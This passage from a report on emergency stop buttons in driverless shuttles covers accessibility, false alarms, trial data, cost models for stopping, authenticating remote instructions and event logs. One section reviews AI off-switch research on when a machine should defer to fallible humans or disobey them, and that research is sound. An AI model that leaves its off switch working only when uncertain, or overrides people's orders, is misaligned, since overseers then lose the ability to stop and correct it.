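The findings about wheelchair users imply that they need more than a button within reach. They must be able to stop the shuttle, call for help and unfasten the chair without leaving the wheelchair space. Helpers need a second strap release that they can find without instructions. If someone presses the stop button beside that space, the control centre can assume that a passenger may need the ramp, even if no one has registered a disability.

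Passengers should be able to find and recognise each control by touch. The stop button needs a different shape from the call button and should be in the same place in every shuttle in a fleet, because a blind passenger can't search the walls of an unfamiliar cabin filled with smoke. Pressing the stop button should produce a sound, a light and a vibration. A deaf passenger also needs a text line to the operator that opens at the same time as the voice line. One participant in the British study said he would have to tell emergency staff he couldn't hear well. The operator can tell them for him.

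If a shuttle plays a three-second spoken instruction in four languages, one after another, the last group waits nine seconds before hearing a word it understands. A green arrow over the safe door immediately reaches everyone who can see it. For passengers who can't, the shuttle should play the instruction in the local language first. Recordings in other languages can follow once people are moving.

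Passengers who never use a smartphone must be able to do everything essential with a button, a handle and their voice. An app can add useful functions, such as a stored profile of a passenger's needs that rescuers can read. A transgender participant in the British study liked this idea because she didn't want to announce her gender identity during an alarm.

Finally, each action should take as few steps as possible. Passengers should be able to open the door by pulling one handle in one direction and to stop the shuttle with one press, without lifting a cover first.

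### Children and others who normally have a companion

A person who accompanies a child or a frail relative watches for danger, makes decisions and helps when needed. *Compensating the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (Schräder, Stolte and colleagues, 2021) proposed a vehicle design that would take over these tasks. The design was intended for autoELF, an experimental family car, and existed only as a draft architecture.

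The design divides the companion's decisions into three levels. The highest level decides whether to continue, turn back, choose another destination, stop at once or alert a control room. The middle level picks the stopping place and decides when to unlock the doors. The lowest level moves the locks, doors and lifting platform. If a passenger has a medical emergency, the highest level decides whether and where to drive, and the middle level adapts the driving to the passenger's condition. Cameras and other sensors could detect a fall or measure breathing.

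Schräder and colleagues also point out that a hand-operated door release protects passengers from a failed motor only if they can work it. A lever by the door may be useless to a wheelchair user travelling alone at night. The same shuttle is safer for that person at noon if six other passengers are there to pull the lever. A second, independent motor or battery for the door would help at both times.

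They would therefore extend the operational design domain, which normally covers only conditions outside the vehicle, to the passengers. It could include a minimum age, certain abilities, a maximum journey time or a human helper within a set distance. Having a helper nearby is practical for a shuttle. On a 4.8-kilometre loop with two staff at opposite points, the nearer one would never be more than 1.2 kilometres away by road. Cycling at 15 km/h, that person could reach a stopped shuttle in less than five minutes, which is too late to get a child out of the smoke but soon enough to take charge of the child afterwards.

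This is easier in a family car, where the users are known. The researchers note that a profile can list each person's needs in advance and that strangers are rarely a threat. A shuttle that accepts transit cards may not detect that a child has boarded alone. Without an attendant, enforcing a minimum age is mostly up to parents, so the shuttle has to be reasonably safe for a younger child who rides anyway.

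There is little direct evidence on how children would cope. All the children in the British study had a parent with them, and one of them, a 12-year-old, thought that children below a certain age shouldn't travel alone. In the Estonian survey, 20.5% accepted a shuttle only with an operator on board, and 7% would not accept one at all. Kalda and colleagues report these as opinions on using shuttles in general, but the answer options match their question about letting children ride. If the figures belong to that question, nearly three quarters would let a child travel with no staff on board. The published results don't give the child's age, which matters a great deal.

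After the eight passengers have left the smoke, someone needs to stay with the child until a guardian, the police or the operator's staff arrive. Asking two unrelated adults to wait is better than relying on one stranger. The remote operator should keep talking to them through the outside loudspeaker or by phone, and call the guardian.

Adults with dementia pose a harder problem, because they may wander off and nobody may recognise that they need help. An ability requirement would reduce this risk by excluding them, but it would also exclude many of the people the Detroit shuttle was meant to serve. Schräder and colleagues leave open how far assumptions about users can become formal rules. Voluntary registration that alerts the control centre when such a passenger boards would be less intrusive than a test, but it would miss those whose families haven't registered them.

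A companion's decisions may also differ from what the accompanied person wants, and the same conflict would arise with a vehicle that takes the companion's place. Keeping a door shut until a child's parent arrives is sensible on an ordinary trip but could kill the child in a fire. Any such lock must therefore release as soon as somebody has requested a stop and the shuttle is stationary, even if this lets a child step out alone.

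## False alarms, misuse and forged instructions

A passenger who presses the stop button after noticing smoke does the right thing, even if the smoke came from a vape and the stop delays seven other people. The same signal could have come from a tourist who wanted the next stop, a bored teenager, or someone outside who had broken into the vehicle's network. Each case calls for a different remedy, even if the shuttle can't distinguish them when the signal arrives.

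The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium defined two of these cases in 2019. "Misuse" is incorrect use by passengers who, like the tourist, don't properly understand the system. "Abuse" is intentionally defeating a safety measure to make the vehicle do something its designers did not intend. On a strict reading, the definition of abuse excludes the teenager if the button has no cover or other safeguard to defeat.

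Neither definition fits the passenger who mistook vapour from a vape for smoke, because that passenger understood the button and made an honest mistake. The consortium presumes that any use outside an emergency is misuse or abuse, yet it also lets passengers decide what counts as an emergency. A transport operator should leave that decision to passengers and never treat an honest mistake as an offence. Forgery, in which an instruction comes from someone other than its apparent sender, is a separate problem that no button design can solve.

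### Deterrents and the passengers they defeat

Every deterrent against false alarms can also stop someone with a real emergency.

| Deterrent | What it prevents | Whom it may defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Presses by elbows and bags | Someone with weak hands; a child who thinks a covered button is forbidden |
| Two-step action | Accidental and impulsive presses | A frightened passenger who completes only the first step |
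| Warning label | Confusion with the next-stop button; some pranks | A blind passenger; a child who can't read; anyone unsure whether the danger is serious enough |
| Placement out of the way | Pranks and accidental presses | A wheelchair user; a small child; anyone who has never noticed the button |
| Exclusion from the service | Repeated abuse by registered customers | Someone who depends on the shuttle and fears losing it |
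| Fine | Abuse by people who expect to be caught | A teenager or a poor passenger who isn't sure the danger is real |

Two-step controls also conflict with established practice for machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous systems, cites ISO 13850, an international standard that requires a single human action to start an emergency stop.

The best evidence on placement comes from escalators. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons, for fear that pranksters would make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. Even a marked button may go unused. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston trapped a man by his shirt, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the nearby button. He died ten days later.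 The Boston-area authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they are a reason to show passengers the button before they need it.

Some robotaxis have emergency buttons that are hard to find. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes an SOS button in cars run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. It was in an inconspicuous spot above the front passenger seat, and the researchers found nothing in the car that explained it. One participant looked for such a button and couldn't find one.

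Penalties do less harm if they spare honest mistakes. London's railway byelaws punish people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and a passenger who smells something burning has reasonable cause even if there is no fire. MOIA asks its test riders to press the red button only in a "real emergency". The London wording is better for a shuttle because riders often can't tell whether an emergency is real.

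Enforcement is also difficult. Perez points out that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to establish afterwards who did. A cabin camera and several separate buttons make it easier to identify that person, but a transport operator can't easily exclude someone who boards with an anonymous transit card. Exclusion would therefore fall mainly on registered passengers, some of whom may have registered because they need help.

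### How often passengers stop a shuttle

Published figures are scarce, and most come from the companies and projects that ran the trials. The manufacturer EasyMile reports in *The road is there to share with driverless shuttles* that neither passengers nor the remote supervisor stopped its shuttle by hand during a ten-month trial on a 600-metre route. It doesn't give the number of passengers, so a rate can't be calculated.

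Sohjoa Last Mile's *The Kongsberg Pilot* (2022) describes a shuttle that ran in a Norwegian technology park in 2021. EasyMile required zero "passenger incidents", which included both manual interventions by passengers and inappropriate behaviour, before it would let the shuttle run without an operator on board. The project reports that the shuttle met this target in the first three phases, while carrying 46 passengers over 1,628 kilometres. This is weak evidence that passengers rarely press the button, because if one passenger in 16 pressed it on average, 46 passengers would still produce no presses about 5% of the time. The shuttle carried another 112 passengers after the operator left, but the project does not report their interventions separately.

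Another target allowed fewer than 0.1 emergency stops per hour in autonomous mode. The shuttle made 241 such stops in the first three phases, or about one per hour at its average speed of 6.7 km/h, yet the project's summary doesn't list this target among those the project missed. EasyMile was willing to disregard stops caused by programming errors, which may explain the discrepancy.

The shuttle braked automatically far more often than in response to passengers. Some of these automatic stops are also false alarms. Zhong and colleagues found that the Detroit shuttle's laser sensors could register steam as a solid obstacle, which sometimes made the vehicle brake and accelerate repeatedly. An operator worried about needless stops should therefore start with the sensors.

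Passengers pressed the button on 28 of the 62 Berlin rides, or 45%, but Nordhoff and colleagues had told them they could. The Utah Department of Transportation carried 6,878 riders, always with staff on board, but its summary doesn't report how often passengers pressed a button. None of these trials shows how often passengers would stop a shuttle in normal service without an attendant.

### When to stop at once

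The case for letting anyone stop the shuttle compared obeying a request with ignoring it. In practice, the shuttle usually has to choose between stopping in path and driving on to a safer place. Let *C* be the cost of stopping in path, which arises whether or not the alarm is real. Let *H* be the harm that an immediate stop prevents if the alarm is real, and *p* the probability that it is. The shuttle should stop at once only when

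*pH* > *C*.

At *p* = 0.05, *H* must exceed 20*C*.

*C* includes falls in the cabin, delay and danger to other road users. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects cases in which an automated vehicle made matters worse by stopping, including some in which it blocked emergency services. Other vehicles can also hit a stationary shuttle. In Las Vegas in 2017, an attendant pressed an emergency stop button when a shuttle had almost stopped behind a reversing truck. The truck hit the shuttle 11 seconds after it stopped, while the people on board were waving at the driver, according to METRO Magazine.

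The numbers in this example are illustrative. Stopping in path causes 1 unit of harm on a quiet street at 20 km/h and 50 units on a fast road at 50 km/h. The next safe stopping place is 100 seconds away, and in a real emergency each second of delay adds 2 units of harm, so *H* is 200.

| Probability that the alarm is real | *H* needed on the quiet street | *H* needed on the fast road |
|---|---|---|
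| 1% | More than 100 | More than 5,000 |
| 5% | More than 20 | More than 1,000 |
| 30% | More than 3.3 | More than 167 |

The shuttle should stop at once in all three cases on the quiet street, but on the fast road only if the alarm is at least 25% likely to be real.

A cabin camera can change that probability without delaying the stop. Suppose it shows signs of trouble in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms. The probability of a real emergency then rises from 5% to about 30% if the camera shows trouble, and falls to about 1% if it doesn't. The shuttle should still stop at once on the quiet street in either case, so the camera image affects the decision only on the fast road.

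The vehicle could also ask, "Is this an emergency?" The question and answer take five seconds, during which the vehicle travels 28 metres at 20 km/h or 69 metres at 50 km/h. If the emergency is real, the delay adds 10 units of harm. Suppose passengers answer "yes" or stay silent after 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. The table shows the average gain per press, compared with always driving on to the safer place.

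| Response to a press | Quiet street | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop at once | 9.0 | −40.0 |
| Stop at once only if the camera shows trouble | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Ask, then stop after a "yes" or silence | 8.9 | 1.9 |

Any check makes the result slightly worse on the quiet street, but both checks turn a large loss into a small gain on the fast road. The example assumes that the passenger who pressed the button is also the one who answers, which may be false if an attacker is on board.

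*H* is smaller when a safe place is close. If a lay-by is four seconds away, *H* is 8 and *pH* is 0.4, so even on the quiet street the shuttle should drive to it. In the smoke case, the camera shows haze, which raises *p* to 30% and *pH* to 2.4. The shuttle should stop at once unless losing the kerb raises *C* above 2.4. Losing the kerb probably does so with a wheelchair user on board, but in thick smoke each second would add far more than 2 units to *H*.

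The same numbers can be used to judge a deterrent. Of 1,000 presses, 50 are for real emergencies. Suppose a cover prevents 80% of the false presses but also 10% of the real ones. On the quiet street, the cover avoids 765 stops, and so 765 units of harm, but loses 1,000 units of benefit from five real emergencies. The true loss is larger because a passenger who can't open the cover gets no stop at all. A slow shuttle should therefore do without strong deterrents, even if they work well. On a fast road, where each stop does 50 units of harm, a vehicle that stops for every press would gain from the cover.

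### When a machine should defer to people who err

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines a more general version of this problem, which is when a machine should let a person switch it off if that person may be wrong. In the paper's model, a robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. A perfectly rational human stops the robot exactly when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is never less than the robot can get by deciding alone, and it is more whenever *U* might be either positive or negative.

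For a shuttle, the action is to continue the trip. Suppose continuing is worth 1 unit on 9,999 of every 10,000 trips and −200 on the other, when there is an emergency the ADS can't detect. Without a stop button, the average trip is worth 0.98 units. With a button and a perfectly rational passenger, it is worth almost 1, entirely because the passenger knows about the emergency.

If a human makes mistakes, the benefit of waiting for their decision grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the human's choices become more random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They consider it irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving. They add that this reasoning clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

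The toddler example is a serious objection to giving children a stop button, but it concerns mistakes about driving. An ADS can assess the road with near certainty while having almost no information about the cabin, where an eight-year-old can recognise smoke. The objection is stronger for a two-year-old, who might press any red button within reach, but removing the button would also take it away from the other seven passengers.

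The most dangerous design would be an ADS that treats the absence of a detected fault as proof that nothing is wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to infer what that person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the inferring robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. This depends on the robot having a good model of what matters to the person. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features that mattered to the person obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to a robot's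 model made it more obedient. The researchers therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

If a passenger smells smoke and asks to stop in the middle of an empty road, an ADS without a smoke detector has no data showing a problem, so the request looks like a mistake. The better its driving record, the more tempting it is to trust the system over the passenger.

Several assumptions behind these results fail on a shuttle with anonymous passengers:

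- **One person gives repeated orders.** Milli and colleagues let the robot learn from a series of orders. A shuttle passenger may press the button once in a lifetime, and the next press will probably come from someone else. Their most relevant result concerns the first order: one common method of inference follows it whenever some plausible set of preferences would make it the best choice.
- **Mistakes are mostly unimportant.** The human in the off-switch game errs mainly when little is at stake, whereas panic causes errors when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of error and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.
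- **Asking costs nothing.** Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, still assume free human feedback, but a five-second question can take the shuttle 28 metres further.
- **The human knows everything the machine knows.** Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. They find that when each side has information the other lacks, the best joint strategy can require the machine to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. On a shuttle, the passenger knows about the chest pain and the ADS knows about the tunnel.
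- **Everyone wants the same thing.** An attacker and his victim don't, and neither do a sick passenger and a commuter in a hurry.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) examines what happens when several people share one machine. Ideally, nobody could gain by adjusting their behaviour to what others do. Under the paper's conditions, when people care mainly about what the machine does for them later, the only basic rules that achieve this either limit the machine to two outcomes or let one person decide. In a follow-up under the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem by having people first do enough of the work themselves to reveal what they want, but bus passengers do no such work.

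A stop button that any passenger can press has two outcomes: the shuttle stops or continues. Someone who wants to stop has no reason to do anything but press it, whatever the others want. Adding a third outcome, such as driving to a hospital, can give passengers a reason to lie. For example, a passenger who lives near the hospital might claim to have chest pain. This supports keeping the button simple and leaving the choice of destination to the remote operator. A simple button doesn't prevent pranks, since a prankster does want the shuttle to stop.

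### Checking instructions from outside the cabin

In the off-switch game, the robot benefits from obeying because the human's choice is evidence of what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which can also switch the robot off but provides no such evidence. A forged instruction is worse than a lightning strike because its sender may intend harm.

Only someone on board can press a button in the cabin, but an instruction sent over the network could come from elsewhere. The vehicle therefore has to authenticate it by checking who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. A common method is a digital signature. The control centre signs each message with a secret key, and the vehicle checks the signature with a matching public key that can't create new signatures. The message should also name the vehicle and include the time and a number that the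 vehicle accepts only once. Otherwise someone could record a genuine "move off" instruction and resend it while a passenger was on the ramp.

A valid signature doesn't prove that an instruction is sensible or that an honest employee sent it. The vehicle must also check that the sending account is allowed to give that kind of instruction, and the ADS must still refuse to move with a door open. Two people should have to approve any instruction to the whole fleet, because even a false order to stop could block a city if it reached 100 shuttles. If someone telephones claiming to be a police officer, the control centre can ring back through the police dispatcher's known number. It doesn't need to do this if the request is only to keep one shuttle stationary.

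The European Commission's regulation requires protection from unauthorised access under UN Regulation 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Its approval form requires a cybersecurity approval for the vehicle type and a certificate for the company's cybersecurity management system. To get the approval, the manufacturer has to identify and reduce the risks to that vehicle and test the protections. The management system covers how the company finds, monitors and responds to threats from development until after the vehicles are in use. Regulation 155 is addressed to manufacturers, so the transport operator still has to protect its own staff accounts, for example by closing them on the day an employee leaves.

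The passenger's stop request must work without a network connection. At Kongsberg, the supervisor needed a stable connection to stop the shuttle remotely, and a temporary workaround for a network problem introduced noticeable delays. Sohjoa Last Mile reports that network problems never took the shuttle out of service, but a passenger's stop button shouldn't depend on the network being that reliable. A button that relied on a connection available 99% of the time would fail in one emergency out of a hundred, and more often if the emergency itself damaged the connection. Anyone who jammed the signal could also prevent passengers from stopping the shuttle.

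The wired connection to the brakes described earlier avoids both problems. If a remote operator can postpone the stop, the vehicle should count down the 20 seconds suggested earlier and accept no extension. An attacker with a stolen operator account could then delay the stop by at most 20 seconds.

### What the records leave out

The European Commission's 2022 rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to record events including requests and inputs from the remote operator, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the resulting minimal risk condition, detected collisions, and failures of the ADS or the vehicle. Each entry needs a date, a position, a time accurate to within one second and, "as appropriate", a reason. The vehicle must protect the data against manipulation and keep them retrievable if the main power supply fails.

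A passenger's request is not on the list of required entries, and the European Commission's March 2026 amendment did not add it. If the request leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, the manufacturer can enter it as the reason. But if a passenger presses the button and nothing happens, there is no manoeuvre and so no required entry, even though investigators most need evidence in these cases.

The required record also leaves out the time of the press, so if a shuttle starts to brake eight seconds later, the record may show only the braking. Even the recorded reason for braking may be hard to find after a crash. The rules require the event data recorder, the device investigators read after a collision, to provide the ADS events of the last 30 seconds, but not the reasons for them. Investigators would have to get those from the fuller record, and EU or national law governs access to it.

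These omissions affect who gets the blame. Suppose a passenger dies in the smoke after the shuttle has driven on for 40 seconds. A record of button presses would show whether the ADS ignored a press, the remote operator postponed the stop, or nobody pressed the button until too late. Without one, survivors would have only their memories to challenge a company log that shows no press. A record also protects the company if someone falsely claims to have pressed the button, and passengers if the company accuses them of abuse.

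The records are just as important for estimating *p*, which the decision rule depends on. To estimate it, an operator must count presses and find out what caused them. If 5% of alarms are real, a sample of 400 presses gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. A small service might take years to collect that many, so operators would have to pool their data.

The log entry for each button press should give the time, the button, the vehicle's speed, when braking began, and any postponement or release by an operator. Someone should later classify the press as a real emergency, an honest mistake, misuse, abuse, forgery or unknown. The transport operator benefits from choosing "abuse" because that makes the passenger responsible for the delay, so an outside reviewer should check a sample of these classifications. The entry can identify the button without identifying the passenger.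 Video that identifies people should be kept only after an injury, a suspected crime or a dispute, since passengers may hesitate to press a button if they expect every press to go on their record.
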